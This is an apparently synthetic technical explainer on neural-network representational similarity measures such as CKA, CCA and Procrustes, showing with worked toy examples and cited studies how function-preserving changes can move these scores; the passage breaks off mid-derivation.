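# Changing Neural Network Similarity Scores Without Changing What the Network Does

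## What similarity measures compare

A representational similarity measure is a formula that gives one number for how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph, each neuron in the first layer computes a number, called its activation. Each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it, and the last layer's activations are the network's output (in an image classifier, one score for each possible label). Anyone with access to the network can read the activations of the intermediate layers, but a single layer may produce thousands per input, and nobody can tell by looking whether two such lists are equivalent. Researchers use similarity measures to test whether two networks that started training from different random weights develop similar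 internal activity, or how a wide network differs from a narrow one. Neuroscientists use many of the same formulas to compare a model's activity with brain recordings.

The best-known of these measures in machine learning is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing networks. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) still describes CKA as widely used, but also cites a warning about it from *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). In that paper, Davari, Horoi and colleagues greatly raised and lowered the CKA scores of small image classifiers while barely changing the share of images that the networks labelled correctly.

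### The representation matrix

A researcher runs a fixed set of $N$ inputs, called the probe inputs, through a network and records the activations of one layer. The result is a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. This report calls that matrix a representation, as does the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). Running the same probe inputs through another network, or reading another layer of the same network, gives a second matrix $Y$ with the same number of rows but often a different number of columns.

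Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ is not a useful way to compare them, even when their sizes match, because column 17 of $X$ has no particular relation to column 17 of $Y$. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) points out that the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves the network's output exactly the same. Nothing makes two training runs from different random weights put the same feature in the same place.

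Kornblith and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to match neurons between networks. Li and colleagues (2015) paired neurons by how strongly their activations correlate. Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for a group of neurons in each network such that weighted sums of either group's activations could reproduce the other's. They found that the largest such groups in the middle layers were very small. A single neuron in one network may correspond to a combination of many neurons in another.

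A useful similarity measure has to give the same score for some pairs of matrices that look quite different. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a representation leaves the score unchanged. Three kinds of transformation matter most here.

A rotation turns all the rows together about the origin, preserving every distance and angle between them. The term here also covers reflections and reorderings of the neurons, which together with rotations are called orthogonal transformations. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and squash others, as long as some matrix can undo the change. A measure should arguably ignore these maps too, since the next layer's weights could undo them, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all invertible linear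 maps cannot tell full-rank representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) divides similarity measures into two groups by how they get their invariances. Some align one representation with the other before comparing them. Others, including CKA, compare the internal structure of each representation, so they need no alignment.

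### Linear CKA, step by step

A toy example uses four probe photographs: a cat by day, a cat at night, a truck by day and a truck at night. Network A has a layer with one neuron, whose activation is 1 for both cats and −1 for both trucks. Network B has a layer with two neurons. Its cat-or-truck neuron has the same activations as A's neuron, and its day-or-night neuron has an activation of 0.5 for both day photographs and −0.5 for both night photographs.

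Start by centring the columns, which means subtracting from each neuron's activations their average over the probe inputs. A constant that a neuron adds for every input then drops out. (In the example the averages are already zero.)

Next, build a table for each network that compares inputs with inputs:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive when the two activation vectors point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Network A's table has 1 for any two pictures of the same thing and −1 for a cat and a truck. In network B's table, the two cats score 0.75 because their pictures differ in time of day, and a daytime cat with a night-time truck scores −1.25. Both tables are four by four, whatever the number of neurons, and neither depends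 on the order of the neurons, so the tables can be compared without matching neurons between the networks.

Then multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes this as reshaping each table into one long vector and taking the dot product of the two vectors. Up to a constant factor the sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, an older statistic for detecting dependence between two sets of variables. The toy networks give 16. That figure would grow if someone merely doubled all the activations, so the last step divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

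$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two tables. The numerator in the right-hand form is a sum of squares, so CKA cannot fall below 0. It reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. For networks A and B, CKA is 16 / (4 × 4.12), or 0.97.

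That is a high score for two layers of which one distinguishes day from night and the other does not. Kornblith and colleagues give the reason in an expanded version of the formula. Split each representation into its principal components, the mutually perpendicular patterns of variation across the inputs, and write $p_i$ for the $i$-th pattern in $X$, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ for the amount of variance it carries. Let $q_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the corresponding pattern and variance in $Y$. Then

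$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(p_i^\top q_j)^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i^2\right)\left(\sum_j\mu_j^2\right)}}$$

Each pair of patterns counts in proportion to its variance. In network B, the cat-or-truck pattern has four times the variance of the day-or-night pattern. The denominator squares these variances, making the ratio 16 to 1, so the day-or-night neuron has little effect on the score.

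How lopsided a representation is in this respect can be put in one figure, the participation ratio:

$$\dim_{PR}(X)=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio estimates how many directions carry most of the variance. It ranges from 1, when a single direction carries all the variance, to the number of neurons, when all directions carry equal shares. Network B's layer has a participation ratio of 25/17, about 1.5. Davari and colleagues note that the effective dimensionality of real layers is far below their number of neurons. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that the networks had only about ten dimensions in common in a late layer of 64 neurons. A few directions can therefore determine the CKA of a wide layer.

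Some studies replace the dot product in the second step with one of many alternatives, the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. A smaller bandwidth $\sigma$ gives more weight to close neighbours, and researchers usually set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found little difference between the two kernels in most of their experiments, and most researchers still use the dot product. "CKA" without qualification means this linear version.

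### CKA maps and probe inputs

Researchers seldom stop at one pair of layers. A CKA map is the grid of values for every pair, with the entry $M[i,j]$ giving the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$. Suppose the toy photographs pass through a four-layer network in which the day-or-night signal starts strong and fades with depth. The cat-or-truck and day-or-night neurons have strengths 0.5 and 1 in layer 1, 1 and 1 in layer 2, and 1 and 0.5 in layer 3, and only the cat-or-truck neuron remains in layer 4. The map is then:

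| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1** | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| **Layer 2** | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| **Layer 3** | 0.47 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| **Layer 4** | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The diagonal is always 1 because every layer matches itself, and the map is symmetric about the diagonal. Researchers print these maps as coloured squares and infer structure from the patterns. In Kornblith and colleagues' data, the map of a 62-layer residual network (a design in which shortcut connections carry activations past blocks of layers) shows a regular grid because the activations just after each shortcut resemble one another and those inside the blocks do not.

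Much of CKA's reputation probably comes from a test in the same paper. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the same layer of the other. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten such networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and used each measure to find the matching layers by highest similarity. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression from one layer to the other, and 1.4% and 10.6% with two versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older, popular method. On transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the results were much closer and all the measures did reasonably well.

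A CKA value also depends on the probe inputs. If these are only the two daytime pictures, the day-or-night neuron becomes constant, centring removes it, and the CKA between networks A and B rises from 0.97 to exactly 1. The number of inputs matters too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models stabilised at about 10,000 pictures, ten for each ImageNet class, and that an RBF version with a small bandwidth needed 30,000. Using enough pictures gives a stable value for that kind of picture, but the value may differ for another kind.

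### Other measures

**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations $\rho_i$ over the $D$ neurons of the smaller layer:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,v_i}\,\mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\rho_i$$

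Because CCA can combine neurons using any weights, it gives the same value after any invertible linear map, and a low-variance direction counts as much as a high-variance one. Two variants reduce the influence of weak directions. SVCCA first discards the weakest principal components, usually keeping 99% of the variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations. Neither variant is invariant to all invertible linear maps, and PWCCA is not even invariant to rotation.

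**Procrustes similarity** says how well one representation can be rotated onto the other. The calculation goes through the normalised Bures similarity (NBS), here for centred $X$ and $Y$:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},\qquad \mathrm{Procrustes}(X,Y)=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\bigl(\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)\bigr)$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main axes. Harvey and colleagues proved that NBS equals the cosine of the smallest angle between $X$ and any rotated copy of $Y$, so NBS performs an alignment even though it appears only to compare tables. The rescaling to a score between 0 and 1 follows *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024). Rotation and uniform scaling don't change either score, but the plain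 Procrustes distance, $\min_Q\|X-YQ\|_F$ over all rotations $Q$, changes with scale. Unlike CKA, the angle also obeys the triangle inequality, as a proper distance should.

CKA and NBS start from the same matrix, $X^\top Y$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA adds up the squares of its singular values, $s_i^2$, while Procrustes adds up the singular values themselves, $s_i$. Squaring gives more weight to the large ones, so weak directions count for less in CKA.

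**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network it fills a table $S$ with the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, writes the entries below the diagonal as a list $v(S)$, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(v(S_X),\,v(S_Y)\bigr)$$

The invariances of representational similarity analysis depend on how it compares pairs of activation patterns. With Euclidean distances, the score does not change when the activations are rotated or uniformly scaled. The version that Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008 used correlations between the patterns, and its score can change under rotation.

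**Nearest-neighbour overlap** is a local measure. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs whose activations lie closest to it in each network, $\mathcal{N}_X^k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_Y^k(i)$, and take the share of the combined list that appears in both, averaged over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_X^k(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_Y^k(i)|}{|\mathcal{N}_X^k(i)\cup\mathcal{N}_Y^k(i)|}$$

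If cosine similarity measures closeness, rotating the representations or scaling them uniformly does not change the score. Moving two distant clusters closer together or further apart has little effect, as long as each input keeps its neighbours.

The last column of the table below applies each measure to the toy networks A and B.

| Measure | After rotation | After uniform scaling | After any invertible linear map | A and B |
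|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | same | same | changes | 0.97 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | same | same | same | 1.00 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | same | same | changes | 0.89 |
| Procrustes similarity | same | same | changes | 0.70 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation) | same | same | changes | 0.98 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (cosine, $k=1$) | same | same | changes | 1.00 |

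The same pair of layers scores between 0.70 and 1.00, depending on the measure. CCA gives 1.00 because A's only neuron has an exact counterpart in B, while Procrustes similarity gives 0.70 because no rotation can remove B's extra neuron. Whether 0.9 is a high score therefore depends on the measure, and Cloos and colleagues found no threshold for a good score that held across measures, or even across datasets for one measure.

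### Behaviour and its stand-ins

These formulas don't use the network's output unless someone applies them to the last layer. A network's behaviour is its outputs, so in the strict sense two networks behave the same if they give the same output for every possible input. A change to a network's internals that keeps all its outputs the same is called a function-preserving change, such as swapping two neurons along with their outgoing weights. Algebra can sometimes prove that a change is function-preserving, but experiments have to use substitutes for this strict test because nobody can run a network on every possible input.

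Accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly, is the most common and the weakest measure of similarity between networks. It reduces thousands of answers to one number, so two networks can have the same accuracy while getting different inputs right. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of inputs on which their predicted labels differ can be anywhere between $|e_1-e_2|$ and $e_1+e_2$ (or 1, if the sum is larger). For example, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in Davari and colleagues' experiments labeled 85.9% of test images correctly. A second network with the same accuracy could disagree with it on anywhere from none to 28.2% of the images.

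Comparing the two networks' outputs on each input closes this gap. The usual measure is the disagreement rate, the fraction of inputs on which their top labels differ. A stricter comparison also uses the probabilities assigned to the labels. If one network labels a picture "cat" with 51% confidence and the other does so with 99%, their labels agree but may differ after a slight change to the picture.

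Two networks that agree on every input in a test set may still differ on other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that easy inputs can make two networks look more alike than they are, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal the differences. For example, one network might recognise ships by their shape and another by the blue around them, and ordinary photographs of ships at sea would not reveal this difference. Some studies therefore also measure accuracy on shifted data, such as images with added blur or noise. This catches differences that the ordinary test set misses, but two networks with the same accuracy on shifted data can still make mistakes on different inputs.

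The choice of stand-in for a network's behaviour matters throughout the rest of this report. Davari and colleagues, for instance, trained their altered networks to imitate the originals' outputs, but they report accuracy as their evidence that behaviour did not change.

There is reason to expect a similarity score to carry some information about behaviour. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA can be read as averages over many tasks that someone might want to solve with a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Each task has a best weighted sum in each network, and the score is the average agreement between the two networks' answers. However, a network's next layer has only one set of weights. Any part of the representation that those weights do not use has no effect on the output, though it may have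 a large effect on the average.

Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. Networks that give the same outputs can have the same or different representations. This leaves open whether someone can set the similarity score at will without changing the network's behaviour, and whether it would matter if they could.

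## Why the same behaviour allows many representations

A classifier computes its label scores from the last hidden layer with a single matrix of weights. Let $h(x)$ be that layer's activations for input $x$, $W$ the weights and $b$ a constant for each label, so that the scores are $Wh(x)+b$. Take any vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ and any function $g$ that assigns one number to each input, and add $g(x)v$ to the activations:

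$$W\bigl(h(x)+g(x)v\bigr)+b=Wh(x)+b+g(x)\,Wv=Wh(x)+b$$

When $Wv=0$, the scores stay the same for every input, whatever $g$ is, so $v$ points along an ignored direction. In a layer of 512 neurons with 10 classes, $Wv=0$ is ten equations in 512 unknowns, which leaves at least 502 independent ignored directions. If only the label probabilities matter, there is usually one more, because adding the same number to all ten scores does not change the probabilities.

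In the toy example from the previous section, suppose network B's output weights use only its cat-or-truck neuron. The day-or-night neuron is then an ignored direction, and its strength $s$ can take any value without changing how network B labels any picture. However, $\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=1/\sqrt{1+s^4}$, so CKA falls from 0.97 at the original strength of 0.5 to 0.71 at 1, 0.24 at 2 and 0.11 at 3. When $g$ is a constant for some inputs and zero for the rest, the change is a subset translation, and a single such shift can lower CKA sharply.

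Two things limit this freedom in a real network. First, the earlier layers have to compute $g(x)$. A trained classifier can easily produce a $g$ that is large for trucks and zero for everything else, because it already separates out trucks, but a $g$ that picks out an arbitrary half of all photographs would be much harder. Second, ReLU, the most common activation function in image classifiers, replaces negative values with zero. If $v$ has negative entries, the shift can only grow until some neuron's activation reaches zero. An unlimited shift requires an ignored direction with no negative entries. One exists unless some weighted sum of the ten rows of $W$ is positive for all 512 neurons, which almost never happens with random weights.

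*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) respects both limits by inserting a "nuisance neuron" with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The previous layer computes the neuron's activations, ReLU keeps them from going negative, and no later layer uses them.

The last hidden layer has many ignored directions because there are so few labels. A middle layer of 512 neurons that feeds another 512 may have none, but there are other ways to rewrite it.

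### Exact symmetries

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) identifies which linear changes to a layer the next layer can always undo. These are the invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Au)=B\sigma(u)$ for every $u$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights and biases by $A$ and the next layer's weights by $B^{-1}$ then leaves the network's function unchanged. The allowed matrices depend on $\sigma$. With the sigmoid function, only reorderings of the neurons work. ReLU also allows each neuron its own positive scale factor, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha u)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ when $\alpha>0$. With no activation function, any invertible matrix works.

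Reordering the neurons changes none of the scores in the previous section's table, since it is a special case of rotation. Rescaling individual neurons changes all of them except CCA. To see by how much, suppose that network B's next layer now uses both neurons and that both are ReLU neurons. (An activation of 1 by day and 0 by night becomes 0.5 and −0.5 after centring, so the numbers stay the same.) Multiply the day-or-night neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4. The new network computes exactly the same function, but these are its scores against the original, computed on centred activations:

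| Measure | Network B and its rescaled copy |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.47 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.00 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.80 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.59 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation) | −0.16 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (cosine, $k=1$) | 0.00 |

The overlap falls to zero because the daytime cat's nearest neighbour changes from the other cat to the daytime truck. Braun and colleagues also use a method similar to rescaling, in which they copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. In the table of dot products that CKA compares, adding the copy has the same effect as multiplying the original neuron by $\sqrt2$.

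If a layer's values are randomly rotated just before its ReLU, no new weights in the next layer can undo the rotation for every input, because ReLU cuts off the negative values. Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied either a random rotation or a random reordering and rescaling to one layer just before its ReLU. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks with a rotation lost significantly more accuracy than those with a reordering and rescaling.

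Transformers do allow rotations, in one place. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later blocks take their input from that vector. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that anyone can rotate the residual stream by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ without changing the model's output. The steps are:

1. Multiply the embeddings, which start the stream, by $Q$.
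2. Multiply the output weights of every block by $Q$ too, so that each block adds a rotated vector to a rotated stream.
3. Multiply the input weights of every block, and those of the final output layer, by $Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation.

A normalisation step sits between the stream and each block. In many models this is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). Rotation does not change length, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale after normalising. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this scale generally doesn't commute with a rotation, so it has to be merged into the next weights before the rotation. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, adds that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must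 share one rotation. The rotation does not change CKA or the other rotation-invariant measures, although a neuron-by-neuron comparison would show large differences between the two models.

Older language models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Most rotations change that average, so Ashkboos and colleagues first convert these models to RMSNorm. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes, LayerNorm removes any part of the residual stream that is the same in every coordinate. The all-ones vector is therefore an ignored direction in these models, however large the vocabulary. If a LayerNorm precedes every block and the output head, someone could edit one block's output weights so that the block adds the same large, input-dependent number to every coordinate. The model would produce the same text, but the CKA between its residual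 stream and the original's could fall a long way. This follows from the algebra alone. The change would be easy to detect, because subtracting each activation vector's mean before comparing removes it.

Large language models also have directions that barely affect their output. *SliceGPT* rotates the residual stream onto its principal components and deletes the weakest ones. Ashkboos and colleagues used this to remove up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, OPT 66B and Phi-2, and the models kept 99%, 99% and 90% of their zero-shot task performance. The deleted directions carry little variance, so removing them should hardly change CKA either. Adding variance along such directions would change it.

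### The invariance dilemma

If no function-preserving change can alter a similarity measure's scores, the measure must give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, because replacing one with the other is itself a function-preserving change. Its scores then depend only on the functions, so a researcher might as well compare the outputs directly. A measure that depends on anything else will give different scores to some pair of networks with identical outputs, and someone can change the score by swapping one for the other. This argument applies to every similarity measure, but it doesn't establish how far the score can move, how hard the change is to find, or whether ordinary training ever makes it.

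A more modest aim is to ignore some of the changes, such as all invertible linear maps. The theorem by Kornblith and colleagues from the previous section shows what this costs, and its proof is short. Let $X$ and $Y$ be representations of $n$ probe inputs in layers of $p\ge n$ neurons, both of full rank $n$. Add $p-n$ rows to each so that they become invertible square matrices $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$, and set $A=\hat X^{-1}\hat Y$. Then $\hat XA=\hat Y$, and the first $n$ rows of that equation say $XA=Y$. If a measure $s$ does not change under invertible linear maps, it follows for any third representation $Z$ that

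$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

The score is the same whatever $X$ is. With 500 probe inputs and 512 neurons, a trained network and one with random weights would typically get the same CCA score. Using many more inputs than neurons avoids the problem, but Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are examples in the training set.

The same theorem applies to a measure that ignores only the exact symmetries. Any invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each axis and another rotation. A measure that ignores rotations and the rescaling of single neurons therefore ignores every invertible linear map. A measure should ignore rotations in a transformer's residual stream and rescaling in a ReLU layer, so no informative measure of wide layers can suit both.

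Rotating a representation leaves its CKA score unchanged, but rescaling individual neurons can change it. Kornblith and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that scale carries information. In their experiments, networks that started from different random weights developed similar large principal components, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns along high-variance directions first. This argument is reasonable for networks trained in the ordinary way, but it doesn't apply when someone deliberately multiplies a neuron's output by 4.

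Godfrey and colleagues built versions of Procrustes similarity and CKA for ReLU layers. Their Procrustes version divides each neuron's activations by their overall size, then looks for the best reordering of neurons instead of the best rotation. On 32 pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, it gave 0.62 at the third layer and 0.44 at the tenth, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 for the rotation version. Lower scores are expected because reordering allows far fewer possible matches than rotation. Their version of CKA replaces the dot product with the largest product that any single neuron contributes. In a later edition of the paper, they corrected their claim that this is a valid kernel, so the standard theory behind CKA does not cover it. Rescaling neurons does not affect either version's scores, but changing the activations of a neuron with zero outgoing weights still would.

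The same difficulty affects measures computed from a network's weights alone, without data. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) examined several that researchers use to judge whether a layer is well trained. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first weight matrix by a positive number $b$ and the second by $1/b$ preserves the function, but the choice of $b$ can make almost all of these metrics arbitrarily high or low. One exception is $\alpha$, the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which supposedly lies between 2 and 6 in a good layer. To change $\alpha$, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to about 97% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and reset one layer at a time to its values before training. Many networks stayed accurate with $\alpha$ far outside that range. This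 is weaker evidence than rescaling, which preserves the function exactly, but they also compared outputs and concluded that the function was preserved wherever accuracy was. They cite as a precedent the work of Dinh and colleagues, who used rescaling to show that the flatness of the loss around a trained network could take arbitrary values. In response, researchers developed flatness measures that account for rescaling.

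### What narrows the choice

Braun and colleagues derived equations for every representation that a task allows in two-layer linear networks, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, which have no activation function. For any invertible $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ preserves the output, but this does not produce every solution. The hidden layer may also carry information about parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as $W_2$ cancels it. Braun and colleagues found that most solutions can have almost any table of similarities between the hidden activations of different inputs. As an illustration, they chose a network that solved its task perfectly while the hidden activations of its inputs formed the outline of an elephant.

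In a further experiment, networks moved at random through the set of solutions. The RSA scores between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one layer from another depended mainly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether the two functions were the same.

Some solutions are much more constrained. If the hidden activations and the output weights are together as small as possible, the table of similarities is unique and reflects the task. Braun and colleagues asked what might push a network towards such solutions. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is, up to constants,

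$$\|H\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

where $H$ is the hidden representation. Activity along an ignored direction makes $H$ larger without helping the output, so a network that has to tolerate noisy weights does better without it. Methods that favour small weights, such as weight decay, may have a similar effect, and Godfrey and colleagues mention that weight decay also reduces the freedom to rescale neurons. Two networks may therefore have similar representations because training favoured economical solutions, even though the task permitted many others.

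The equations hold only for linear networks, so Braun and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST. They rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every training image's predicted label the same. Matching labels on training images are only weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged, but the methods that preserve the network's function exactly (nuisance neurons, duplicates and rescaling) also produced similarity tables that did not reflect the task. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the altered networks generally lost accuracy faster than the originals.

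The number of labels partly determines how much of this freedom remains. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a known theorem for models that compute probabilities from dot products between a last-layer vector and one vector per label. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, their last layers are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided that the label vectors and the activations both span the whole space. Ten label vectors cannot span 512 dimensions, so the theorem does not apply to the classifier at the start of this section. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it meets the condition easily. If two models of that kind had identical outputs, CCA between their last layers would be 1, but CKA could be lower.

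Exact equality of outputs is essential, because models with nearly equal outputs can still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models whose activations form one cluster per label, with the clusters in a different order in each model. They then lengthened the label vectors, which makes both models more confident. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the models' output probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA between their representations never rose above 0.001. The arrangement of a model's clusters depends on whether its second-best answer for a picture of a cat is "dog" or "spaceship", but this hardly affects the output when the model is nearly certain that the picture shows a cat.

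Training runs can also reach similar performance with different representations without anyone constructing the difference. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in its last layer. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a CCA of 0.55. Although they performed similarly, their behaviour differed, with a large divergence of about 1.1 between their outputs.

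Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between outputs, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so that differences among unlikely labels count. They proved that two models close by this distance must have similar last layers. The guarantee is hard to use in practice, since their CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to imply any similarity. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations, which suggests that representations can vary less for the same behaviour as networks grow. The theorems cover only the last layer, and whether similar results hold for earlier layers is an open question.

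### Same representation, opposite outputs

The reverse case is easier to build. Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, a master's thesis, took a ResNet-18 already trained on small ImageNet pictures and froze its weights. Two networks shared this base, which turns each picture into 512 features. A mask then set some of the features to zero, different ones in each network, and a final layer learned to tell cats from dogs using the rest. One network trained on the correct labels and the other on flipped labels, so that it learned to call cats dogs. Yellapragada computed CKA and CCA on the features before the mask, and compared the outputs by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities, and by rank correlation. CKA and CCA both came to 0.99 however many features the masks removed, while the outputs differed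 widely:

| Masked share | Validation accuracy | Output divergence | Rank correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0.59 | −0.95 |
| 25% | 97.1% | 0.57 | −0.93 |
| 50% | 96.4% | 0.53 | −0.91 |
| 80% | 93.5% | 0.41 | −0.81 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 0.29 | −0.70 |

(The thesis defines the ratio in the first column as the unmasked share, but a network with every feature masked could not reach 97.7%, so the figures only make sense as the masked share.)

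The high CKA is expected because both networks use the same frozen base. Masking is not needed to make their outputs disagree, since they disagree most in the first row, where nothing is masked. A final layer can reverse a two-way decision by changing the signs of its weights, and no measure applied to an earlier layer could detect that. A high score at one layer therefore does not guarantee that later layers use the two networks' representations in the same way.

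Yellapragada also measured the relationship between CKA and output divergence in networks that had not been manipulated. He trained seven architectures from the VGG, ResNet and MobileNet families on CIFAR-100 and compared them in pairs. The rank correlation between CKA and output divergence was −0.75, so pairs with more similar representations tended to give more similar outputs. However, many pairs with the same CKA had different divergences, and all the CKA values were between 0.3 and 0.8. To cover a wider range, he compared ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks with earlier versions of themselves from the same training run. Divergence fell almost linearly as CKA rose, but the slope differed between the two architectures, so the same CKA value corresponded to a different amount of divergence in each.

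For small agents that learned to cross a grid, the correlation ranged from −0.46 to −0.92, depending on the sizes of the training and test grids. Pairs of untrained networks did not fit the pattern, because untrained networks assign nearly equal probability to every class, so their outputs barely differ whatever their CKA.

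## How shifting some activations moves CKA

Davari and colleagues worked out how linear CKA responds to a subset translation, in which the activations of some inputs all move by the same vector. As the shift grows, the CKA between the original representation and the shifted copy approaches a limit that depends on which inputs move but not on the direction of the shift. This limit is often close to 0.

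### One photograph out of four

The toy photographs from the first section give a small example, which is not in the paper by Davari and colleagues. Suppose a layer has a cat-or-truck neuron and a day-or-night neuron of equal strength. The daytime cat is at (1, 1), the night-time cat at (1, −1), the daytime truck at (−1, 1) and the night-time truck at (−1, −1). The classifier uses only the first coordinate. If we add $t$ to the second coordinate of the daytime cat, the classifier still classifies it as a cat with the same score, however large $t$ is.

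The two columns of the original matrix are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 4, so $\|X^\top X\|_F=\sqrt{4^2+4^2}=4\sqrt2$. In the copy, the second column after centring is the old column plus $t\,(\tfrac34,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$. Its dot product is $t$ with the first column, $4+t$ with the old second column and $4+2t+0.75t^2$ with itself. Putting these into the CKA formula gives

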